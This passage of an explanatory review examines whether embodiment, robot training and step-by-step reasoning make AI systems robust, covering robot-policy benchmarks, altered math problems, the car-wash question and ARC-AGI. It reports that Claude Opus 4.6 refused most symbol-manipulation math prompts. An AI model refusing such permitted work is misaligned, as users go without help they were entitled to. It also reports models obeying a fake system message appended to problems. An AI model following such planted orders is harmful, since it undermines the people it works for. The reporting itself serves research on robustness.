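The middle row shows why the room's advantage is poor evidence that a body helps. The researchers kept the grid flat and changed only the view, so that the agent was always in the middle of a five-by-five window of squares. The marker on the grid had no more of a body than before, but the new view closed 20 points of the 23-point gap between the grid and the room, even though it made the training task harder. The exact share is uncertain because each condition had only five copies of the agent, and scores on the grid varied widely between copies.

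A view centred on the agent may help because what the agent learns about reaching the bed in one part of the grid applies everywhere else. When the bed is one square to the agent's right, the fixed view could be any of 72 different pictures, one for each place the agent could be. A centred view always shows the bed in the same place. Hiding part of the grid without centring the view didn't bring the same gain.

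In another experiment, each instruction named a colour and a shape, as in "find a red ball", and the test used colour-shape pairings left out of training. A classifier that learned from one still image per trial chose the right object 80% of the time. An agent with almost the same network, which walked up to the object, chose correctly every time. Hill and colleagues compare the agent's stream of changing views to data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training pictures.

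That result supports the claim about training data, but it leaves open whether the learner itself has to move. The researchers didn't train a second network on a recording of the agent's views, which might have worked just as well. The networks that Cai and colleagues trained on videos of objects became more robust even though they had no control over the views.

Training with more varied objects helped too. With a larger set, the agent in the 3D room was right more than 90% of the time when placing objects it had not been trained to place. The researchers also taught agents to find something that was "not a box". Agents that had practised such instructions with only six objects followed them correctly for new objects 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing between two objects. With 100 practice objects, the figure rose to 78%.

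### Letting a model move the camera

A system that can't tell from one picture whether a cube is above a bowl could look from another angle. *VABench* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps by having general-purpose models control a simulated robot arm. Each model took notes on a video of the task, then gave the arm commands in millimetres and degrees. It could also move the camera or zoom in, but each camera movement counted towards a limit on actions. In a second version, the model couldn't control the camera and received five fixed views at every step.

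| Model | Tasks completed with a movable camera | With five fixed views |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-max | 57.5% | 27.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.1% | 33.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 54.3% | 30.4% |
| Doubao 2.1 | 15.0% | 5.4% |

The model did much worse with the fixed views than with the movable camera, even though the fixed views gave it five pictures instead of one and let it use all its actions on the arm. Qwen3.8-max put a cube in a bowl in 85% of attempts with the movable camera and 5% without it. Performance fell far less on tasks that required only grasping an object, probably because the fixed views already showed what the model needed.

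Zhang and colleagues leave the cause open. The models may have benefited from choosing a relevant view, or they may have had trouble combining five pictures at once. A version of the experiment with one well-placed fixed camera would help separate these explanations. Each figure in the table comes from a single run of 280 attempts, but the difference was in the same direction for all four models.

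The researchers compared the two camera arrangements only on the ordinary tasks, and completing more of those doesn't show that a model is less brittle. When they changed the shapes or layout in seven of these tasks, models that could move the camera still did worse. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 80% to 48%, and Qwen3.8-max from 78% to 68%.

The results also count against the strongest claim in its simplest form. None of these models had a component trained for controlling robots, yet the best three completed about 60% to 66% of the one-arm tasks, so they must have learned something useful about space and objects without a body. They completed only 11% to 22% of the two-arm tasks.

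### Robots in altered scenes

Robots have bodies and act in the world, so we can test whether that is enough for robustness by checking how well they cope with small changes. Vision-language-action (VLA) models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on web images and text, then train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. Many test the trained model on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket.

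*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one thing at a time in these tasks. The table gives success rates for π0, an influential model from 2024, and for OpenVLA-OFT with and without a camera on the robot's wrist.

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 68.2% |
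| Reworded instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 73.2% |
| Moved room camera | 15.8% | 59.7% | 16.8% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 6.6% | 37.2% | 43.7% |

Some of the camera movements were large, and the benchmark has no human scores. But a person asked to pick up a can would hardly notice if their arm started from a different position.

Rewording the instruction did less harm than moving the camera. To test whether this was because the models understood language well, the researchers gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all. On one group of tasks, its success rate barely changed. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, and the success rate dropped almost to zero. The robot tended to carry on with the original task. In training, the scene had been enough to identify the task, so the model could use it as a shortcut, like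 the water behind the waterbirds, and imitate the demonstrations without using the words.

Several models coped fairly well when extra objects appeared on the table but failed when the target object moved. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) describes robots that reached for an object's usual place after the object had moved, and even after it had been removed. The paper cautions that such cases don't by themselves prove the models had memorised movements.

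### Why a wrist camera helps

After the room camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 60% of the time with a wrist camera and 17% without one. The wrist camera travels with the hand, so its view doesn't change when the room camera moves, and it shows the gap between the gripper and the object up close. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the room camera's picture, three models still succeeded between 43% and 67% of the time. With both pictures black, their success rate was close to zero.

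This resembles the result from the grid, where a view that moved with the agent made new combinations easier. Both gains depend on where the camera is. A wrist camera didn't help with a new starting pose, and it can come loose. In *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026), twisting and sliding the wrist camera lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to an average of 73% across five levels of severity. NORA, a model that doesn't use a wrist camera, was unaffected.

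Changing how a model describes its own movements can have a similar benefit. Most VLA models give the direction of each movement in coordinates fixed to the room, so the numbers for pulling a drawer open change when the drawer faces another way. In *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model first choose axes that suited the situation, then describe the movement along them. On the LIBERO-Plus changes, it scored 70% with a moved camera and 66% from a new starting pose, compared with 60% and 37% for OpenVLA-OFT. The model trained only on ordinary demonstrations, so extra examples of moved cameras can't explain the gain. It also combined a small set of reusable movements, which may have contributed.

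### Faults in the robot's own body

A robot's body can change too. Cui and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed only the hardware, for example by moving a camera, shifting the robot's base or wearing down its gripper pads. Across eight models, the success rate fell from 93% with normal hardware to 91% at the mildest level of change, 77% at the middle level and 51% at the highest. The highest level included turning the room camera by 25 degrees and moving the robot's base by 15 centimetres.

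Some of the faults don't change the camera's picture. For instance, if the calibration between camera and arm is off by 20 degrees, every movement goes in a slightly wrong direction. Training OpenVLA-OFT on the LIBERO-Plus changes improved its handling of moved cameras but did not help with this fault. X-VLA was hardly affected, at 97% compared with 98% normally. X-VLA specifies where the hand should end up, whereas the others specify the next small step. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed destination lets the robot keep correcting the remaining error, while errors in small steps can add up.

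People know roughly where their hands are with their eyes shut, and a robot arm similarly sends the position of its hand to the model that controls it. In LIBERO-RIG, adding noise to this signal did not affect success. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded just as often on one group of tasks even when the signal was completely scrambled, so it was apparently using the camera to locate the arm. That would make it a weak example of embodiment, since it hardly used its body's own signals.

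Other evidence conflicts with this. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) also added noise to the reported hand position in *LIBERO-MOR*, and seven models kept on average only 39% of their normal success. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, nearly always failed in the harshest test with missing body signals. The two benchmarks may have used different amounts or forms of noise. How much these models rely on body signals will remain unclear until somebody runs both versions on the same models.

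### What extra training fixes

Developers can add training demonstrations that include changed conditions. After Fei and colleagues added more than 20,000 of these, success with a moved camera rose from 56% to 93%, but success from a new starting pose rose only from 22% to 30%.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* trained π0.5, the successor to π0, on much less data: ten demonstrations of each of eight tasks. It then tested the model on other tasks with the same five kinds of disturbance. Some disturbances were present from the start, and others appeared while the robot was working.

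| Disturbance | Before extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a new position | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Container in a new position | 71.0% | 73.2% |
| Obstacle in the way | 19.8% | 96.3% |
| Changed camera | 8.1% | 20.8% |
| Changed state of the robot | 78.7% | 91.7% |
| Average | 47.9% | 70.1% |

The average rose by 22 points, 15 of which came from obstacles. Across the other conditions, the average gain was about 9 points. A robot may be able to go round an obstacle in much the same way whatever the task, but changing the camera alters how every picture relates to every movement.

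The benchmark also tested combinations of disturbances without this extra training. π0.5 succeeded 70% of the time under one disturbance and 92.5% under another. If the two caused failures independently, it should have succeeded about 65% of the time under both, but it succeeded 12.5% of the time. Four very different models also scored between 9% and 13%. The benchmark has eight test tasks, so each model may have completed one task and failed the other seven. This could be because the combination made most of the tasks nearly impossible, in which case the result exaggerates the models' weakness.

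Brooks's advice to keep checking the world had little effect on these models. New evidence helps only if the model has learned to change its plan in response. A VLA model usually plans a batch of movements and carries out some of them before it processes a new picture. In five tests where something changed during the task, robots that finished the whole batch before looking again succeeded 21.6% of the time. Checking after half the batch raised this to 24.1%, but checking after an eighth lowered it to 19.2%.

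### Real robots in unfamiliar homes

Simulations leave out much of what makes real kitchens difficult. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested wheeled, two-armed robots in homes that weren't in the training data. The robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms, and could keep going for 10 to 15 minutes. In three real homes, they put dishes in a sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer. The researchers gave credit for partial progress, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink scored about 50%.

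They also varied the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of training examples the same. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of places. The model trained on 104 places did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. As with CLIP, the variety of the data mattered.

Removing the data from other kinds of robot made the model significantly worse, and web images helped it pick out unfamiliar kinds of object. If understanding depended on having one particular body, this data should have been of little use.

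Physical Intelligence announced π0.7, the successor to its π0.5 model, in April 2026. *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model folded laundry with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training data contained no folding by that robot. The company also had experienced operators try the task by remote control. They had folded laundry with the original, smaller robot but never with this one, and the model matched their success rate. This is a rare comparison of people and a model controlling the same unfamiliar body, though people would surely have done better folding with their own hands.

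When told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, Physical Intelligence's model π0.7 made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company found only two training episodes in which its own robots had closed an air fryer, plus some outside data from another type of robot. It opened a trial service with newer models in October 2026, so these results don't show the limit of what its robots can do.

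*RoboArena* (2025), which compared models on real robots at several sites, lists coping with varied viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds as one of the models' main strengths. In LIBERO-Plus's simulated tests, by contrast, moving the camera made models fail much more often. The models in RoboArena had trained on more varied scenes, which probably explains much of the difference. They were less reliable with tools and cloth.

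New tasks remain harder for robots than new rooms. In *LocoManiLab* (2026), which tests models for humanoid robots, the model that did best on unfamiliar tasks completed only 25% of them, compared with 80% of familiar tasks. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave π0.5 a simpler test on a real robot arm. They trained it to rotate a carrot and to push a banana back, and it did both almost perfectly, but it failed when they asked it to rotate the banana. Each object had appeared with only one movement in the few demonstrations, so the model could ignore the name of the skill. A model that processed the object's location separately from the skill transferred the skill without any more experience of acting.

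Models also have trouble with memory. In the simulated tests of *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), no model succeeded in more than 30% of attempts at any task. All of them failed to keep track of objects that went out of view, an ability called object permanence, because they couldn't use earlier pictures. The Waymo that started driving after traffic hid a police officer may have had a similar problem.

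All the real-robot results are rough estimates. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes typical tests as simple and narrow, and *X2Real* (2026) points out that the number of available robots and test sites limits the size of such tests. If a robot succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, for example, its true success rate could be from about 44% to 97%. LIBERO-RIG, by contrast, ran 500 simulated trials for every model and condition.

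### Is this a fair test of embodiment?

Supporters of the embodiment hypothesis can reply that imitation learning doesn't test it. A model that copies recorded movements doesn't choose what to try or find out during training what a different movement would have done, whereas the babies Smith and Gasser describe explore for themselves. A robot trained only by imitation has a body while it works, but it learned from a fixed set of examples, much as an image classifier does.

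Robots also have little experience. π0.5's training data included about 400 hours from wheeled robots in homes. Huber and colleagues estimate that a five-year-old has been awake for about 27,500 hours, so 400 hours is about a month of a child's waking life.

Given this reply, the LIBERO failures don't refute the hypothesis. Those models had trained on narrow sets of demonstrations, and a classifier with equally narrow training would probably have been brittle too. But the reply isn't evidence that embodiment helps, and systems that did learn by acting have also been brittle. Hill and colleagues' agent learned by trial and error but succeeded on only 40% of the new combinations in the fixed-view grid. KataGo learned from games against itself and lost to a simple trick.

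One of the models tested in LIBERO-Plus, RIPT-VLA, had learned by trial and error as well as by imitation. It succeeded 58% of the time with a moved camera and 37% from a new starting pose, almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT. It probably practised only in the standard scenes, without the changes used in the test. Waymo's cars have bodies and far more experience of acting in the world than any household robot, but they still drove into construction zones.

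π0.7 goes beyond imitating people, because its training data include robots' own attempts and the results of trial-and-error practice. It also generalises better than earlier models from the same company. But its developers added videos of people and more detailed instructions as well, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from acting.

A better experiment would train two identical robots on the same stream of pictures, touches and movements. One would choose its own movements, and the other would learn only from the first one's recordings. If the first robot did better in altered kitchens, choosing movements would matter apart from the data it produces. Testing whether a physical body is necessary would take a third learner, trained in a simulation accurate enough to reproduce what the first robot sees and feels. If that learner did as well as the first robot, the benefit would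 come from the experience rather than the physical body.

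## Does step-by-step reasoning reduce brittleness?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These models do much better than earlier ones on altered versions of familiar problems, such as a school arithmetic question with new names and numbers. But in 2026, two smaller reasoning models lost about half their accuracy when researchers changed the format of competition problems. Many leading models that year also still advised people who wanted to wash their cars to walk to the car wash.

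### How the steps work

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) writes the probability of a whole text as a product of these predictions:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

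Developers first train the model to predict the next token in text from the internet. They then turn it into a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. In an example from The Indian Express, a model works through thousands of maths problems and learns which methods lead to the right answer.

Each step the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one, so the steps work like notes on paper. Suppose a cipher moves every letter 12 places forward in the alphabet. To decode "Iqxx", the model can write that I goes back to W, q to e and each x to l, which gives "Well". Few web pages contain messages in this cipher, but counting back through the alphabet is familiar, so the steps turn an unfamiliar problem into a series of familiar ones.

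Written steps also give the model something to check. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested models on altered partial solutions. Leaving out steps or adding unnecessary ones changed the accuracy of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 by at most one point. When the solutions contained mathematical errors, some models found and corrected them, while others continued from the wrong figures.

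### How steps can make things worse

If a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent and one wrong step ruins the answer, it solves a problem of n steps with probability pⁿ:

| Accuracy of each step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 54% | 5% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

A model that gets 99% of steps right solves 82% of twenty-step problems. If it could solve 85% of them by answering immediately, writing out the steps would lower its score. But if the model catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, each step is in effect 99.9% accurate, and it solves 98% of the problems, more than it would by answering immediately.

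The table also shows how a long chain can magnify a small disturbance. If typing errors in the question lowered the accuracy of each step from 99% to 97%, accuracy over twenty steps would fall from 82% to 54%.

Something like this may have happened to GPT-5.4 in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026). With keyboard errors in the prompt, its thinking mode lost 14.7 points of accuracy on average, more than any other leading system in the test. On clean prompts, its thinking and standard modes were about equally accurate. The paper concludes that reasoning amplifies the damage, but it used samples of 100 questions, so differences of a few points between systems could be due to chance.

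### School arithmetic with changed details

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 school word problems that developers have long used to test language models. Because the problems are public, a model may have trained on them. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) checked for this by turning 100 of the problems into templates and making 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. It tested 25 models, each of which read eight worked examples and then wrote out its steps.

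Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Changing only the names had a small effect, and changing the numbers had a larger one. The researchers also made problems longer, for example by adding a further price cut and a discount to a question about the cost of a phone call. Accuracy fell further on these, but longer problems are harder for people too, so the drop is weak evidence of brittleness.

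Mirzadeh and colleagues ran a better test by adding an irrelevant remark to math problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such remarks cut the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small model, by more than 65%. The accuracy of o1-preview, then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, also fell significantly. The researchers suggested that models copy the steps of similar problems in their training data instead of reasoning.

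Some of their other evidence is weaker. They divided the new problems into 50 sets of 100 and were struck that one model's best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points, and another's by about 15. Chance alone could produce gaps this large. If a model is right 80% of the time, its scores on sets of 100 equally hard questions would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart. The expected gap is smaller if some questions are much easier than others, but 12 to 15 points is still not surprising.

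Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models and found a statistically significant change in accuracy for only eight. For five of those eight, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the sizes similar, so some models were failing at harder arithmetic. The reanalysis didn't cover the irrelevant remarks, which remain the strongest part of the original case.

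Newer models do much better on the altered problems. According to *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), when Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned step by step, it scored 1.3 points lower on them than on the originals, and it failed the altered versions of only 1.8% of the problems it had originally solved. Letting it write and run code instead did not make it more robust.

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the same 100 problems in 4,473 ways and graded each alteration by how much it changed the text. She counted a model as collapsing if its accuracy fell below 80% of its normal level. GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, collapsed when the problem included unnecessary material, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. All four models tested, including the reasoning model o4-mini, collapsed when the problem ended with contradictory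 orders, such as a fake system message telling the model to do something else. Contradictory orders also require the model to decide whom to obey, so this isn't purely a test of arithmetic.

Harder problems separate current models more clearly. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rewrote problems from an American mathematics competition in 13 unusual ways:

| Model | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
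| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude Opus 4.6 refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so its drop in performance is weak evidence about its mathematical ability, though a user would still have gone without an answer. The Qwen and Nemotron models are smaller reasoning models with downloadable weights, and they did well on the problems in their normal form. Training a model to reason is evidently not enough to make it robust. GPT-5.4 and Gemini differ from the smaller models in size and training data, so we can't tell from the table what made them more robust.

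*GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) isolated the effect of written steps by testing the same models with and without them on altered school problems in Bangla. Under ordinary prompting, altering the problems lowered scores by 20 to 40 points. Asking for written steps reduced this drop but did not eliminate it, and it lowered the scores of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-120B.

### Common tasks and common answers

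Writing out steps helps less if the model tends towards familiar text in the steps themselves. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would do better on common tasks and when the right answer was likely text, because they are trained mainly to predict internet text. For instance, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply it by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

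The same pattern appeared in language tasks:

| GPT-4's task | What varied | Common or likely | Rare or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin, a word game | The rules | 42% | 23% |

When GPT-4 couldn't decode a sentence, it tended to write a fluent but wrong one. For example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The image models that counted four legs on a three-legged dog made a similar mistake by giving the answer that is usually right.

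McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated part of the test on OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The model did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks. For example, it correctly formed acronyms from the first letter of each word 100% of the time, and from the second letter 99.9% of the time.

The gap returned when the tasks got harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the list into alphabetical order much more reliably than into reverse order. On ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It did about as well on the least likely answers as GPT-4 had on likely ones, but the difference between likely and unlikely answers was no smaller than GPT-4's. It also wrote longer chains of steps for unlikely answers, even on some problems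 that it got right.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons. The model predicts each reasoning step in the same way as any other text, so the steps may tend towards what is common. It may also favour chains of reasoning that end in a plausible answer.

Reasoning has since almost eliminated errors on at least one task of this kind. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) asked six models to count letters, which is awkward for language models because they process tokens instead of single letters. They were right 80.3% of the time with reasoning off and 99.3% of the time with it set to high. No model did worse on any question with reasoning turned on. But the test used only five questions and didn't compare likely answers with unlikely ones, so newer models may still favour the likely answer on harder problems.

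### Analogies in made-up alphabets

Most people who are told that "abcd" becomes "abce" say that "ijkl" should become "ijkm", because the last letter moves one place forward. Other researchers had reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then gave people and models versions with a reordered alphabet or with symbols in place of letters. The prompt listed the new alphabet, so solving the puzzles didn't require guessing its order.

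On the simplest puzzles, people did about as well with the strange alphabets as with the normal one, while the models got much worse. Across all the alphabets, people were right 75% of the time and GPT-4 45%. When the puzzles had one added complication, such as reversing the order of the letters or doubling them, people were right only 36% of the time, against 27% for GPT-4.

A second puzzle showed a grid of digits with one missing. Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap from its usual place at the bottom right, or replaced the digits with symbols:

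| | Original | Gap moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 beat people on the original grids, so an ordinary test would have ranked it as the better reasoner. It could also locate the gap in all nine positions, so it hadn't misunderstood the layout. A likely reason it did better with the gap in the last place is that the answer is then the next thing to write, which is what next-word training prepares a model for, whereas a gap in the middle requires it to use digits on both sides.

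The original researchers disputed the letter results in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024), which presented evidence that language models can generalise to the altered alphabets. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found that another model, Llama 3.1 70B, had the weakness Lewis and Mitchell reported. Its accuracy fell as the alphabet departed further from the normal one. The prompt's wording made a large difference on a third kind of puzzle, matching stories with the same underlying plot. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) found that the larger versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 matched or beat people when the models received a fuller prompt.

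All these results come from models that had no reasoning training and have long since been replaced. On the digit grids, Lewis and Mitchell also told the models to give only the answer. Their experiments are good evidence that people could transfer a simple rule when those models couldn't, but they don't test whether writing out the steps would have helped the models.

### The dispute of 2025

By 2025, reasoning models were common, and researchers disagreed about whether their step-by-step reasoning would work on unfamiliar problems. Chengshuai Zhao, Zhen Tan and colleagues tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training very small language models from scratch, so that they knew exactly what the training data contained. The models learned to transform strings of letters step by step. They were almost perfect on familiar combinations of transformations but failed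 on new ones, though the steps they wrote were often fluent. A little training on the new combinations fixed the failures.

The researchers controlled everything these models had learned, so the results are strong evidence about them but weaker evidence about large models. The small models were trained on only a few letter transformations, while a large model has trained on many procedures that it might recombine.

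In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested leading models of the time on puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small puzzles but almost never solved large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models also began to write fewer reasoning steps, although they had room for more.

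Critics replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the models couldn't fit every move of the largest puzzles into the text they were allowed to write. When the critics asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, models produced one that worked for 15 disks. The researchers had also marked models wrong for not solving larger versions of a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people across a river, though those versions had no solution.

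Compounding errors could also look like a collapse. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model gets 99.9% of moves right and never corrects itself, its success rate falls quickly:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A person writing out a thousand moves by hand would probably slip somewhere too, and the study had no human comparison.

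The objections about answer length and unsolvable puzzles don't explain one result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing that takes 11 and does have a solution. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, while larger river crossings are rare on the web, so the result fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that models do better on common tasks.

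Two other groups found that reasoning steps can lead a model to a wrong answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues built tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy. Some were simple counting questions, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, with irrelevant figures added. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more the figures distracted them. OpenAI's reasoning models were less distracted but were misled when a question resembled a well-known problem. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues added unrelated sentences to maths problems, including a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and found that reasoning models became several times as likely to answer wrongly. An error rate can rise that much and still be low, so the models may still have answered most problems correctly.

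Both groups searched for inputs that models handle badly, and newer models have replaced the ones they tested. The Indian Express reports that AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the summer of 2025. Reasoning models could therefore solve problems that were not close copies of their training problems, even though they could still fail on easy ones.

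### Should you walk to the repair shop?

A few months after the Olympiad, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk, The Indian Express reports. In February 2026, a car wash version of the question spread on social media. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) says one user tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking.

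The question needs no specialist knowledge and hardly any calculation. It resembles ordinary questions about short trips, where walking is good advice, except that here the car has to make the trip too. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly every time.

Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven models with downloadable weights preferred walking or driving. Distance wouldn't matter to a model that understood the car had to be at the destination, but every model's preference for walking weakened as the distance grew, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Needing the car there made driving only somewhat more attractive at every distance. Six of the seven models recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres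 and 3 kilometres.

A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason, such as when it recommends driving for every errand. The researchers therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differed in only one fact. In a pair about a car wash, for example, one customer might want a clean car and the other a gift card. The table shows how often people and models chose the more demanding option, such as driving, when it was necessary and when it wasn't.

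| | When necessary | When unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |

Judged on the first column alone, Claude Opus 4.6 did better than people. Judged on both columns, nine of the ten models tested were worse than people at telling the two cases apart. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only pairs on which most raters agreed.

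Despite these averages, models still did badly on questions like Weeraman's. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model recommended driving only 46% of the time. The researchers tested versions available in July 2026. Developers have released stronger models since, so the current failure rate may be lower.

Telling models to think step by step made almost no difference. For the four models the researchers tried this on, the gap between the two columns changed by about one point at most. This is a limited test of reasoning, because DeepSeek R1 already writes out its steps and the others ran on their default settings. But the result fits the kind of mistake involved, because a model that starts by comparing walking and driving times can get every later step right and still give useless advice.

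A more specific prompt can help, but this fix can itself be brittle. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a template for reasoning about the car-wash question, and the model recommended driving in all 100 attempts. When the researchers put the same template inside the longer instructions of a working product, the model recommended driving in none of 20 attempts with one version and 6 of 20 with another. The researchers also did not test a matching question about a gift card, so the template may simply have made the model favour driving.

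AI models often overlook facts they can state when asked directly. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that hid an impossible premise among figures that prompt calculation, such as a plan to refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, rejected the premise in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. These rates don't apply to everyday questions, because the researchers kept requests that a strong reasoning model had failed. Models rejected the premise less often when a request contained more figures. When asked about the same fact without the surrounding task, models that had accepted the premise could often state what was wrong with it.

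## Can current systems handle situations built to be new?

By late 2026, the strongest AI models could work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need. They did much worse when the software around them threw away their reasoning between moves, and they still fell short of professionals on open-ended work.

In the car-wash question, models had a familiar pattern to follow. To find out what they can do without one, researchers need tasks unlike anything in the training data. ARC Prize, François Chollet and Mike Knoop's foundation, invents such tasks for its ARC-AGI series and keeps many of them private. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person.

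### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet introduced in 2019, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The test taker gets a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. ARC-AGI-2 came out in 2025 with the same format, but its puzzles take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people with no training could solve all of them, while the best entry in that year's contest scored 24%.

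Keeping the puzzles private did not guarantee that they would be new to the models. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how a model can write puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions that work. After millions of rounds, its training covers most of the rules that a private puzzle might use, so little is left to work out during the test. The foundation believes that something like this happened with leading models, whether or not their developers intended it. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta, which is the series' usual colour code but was not mentioned in the prompt. The model had evidently trained on ARC-AGI material, though this doesn't show how much.

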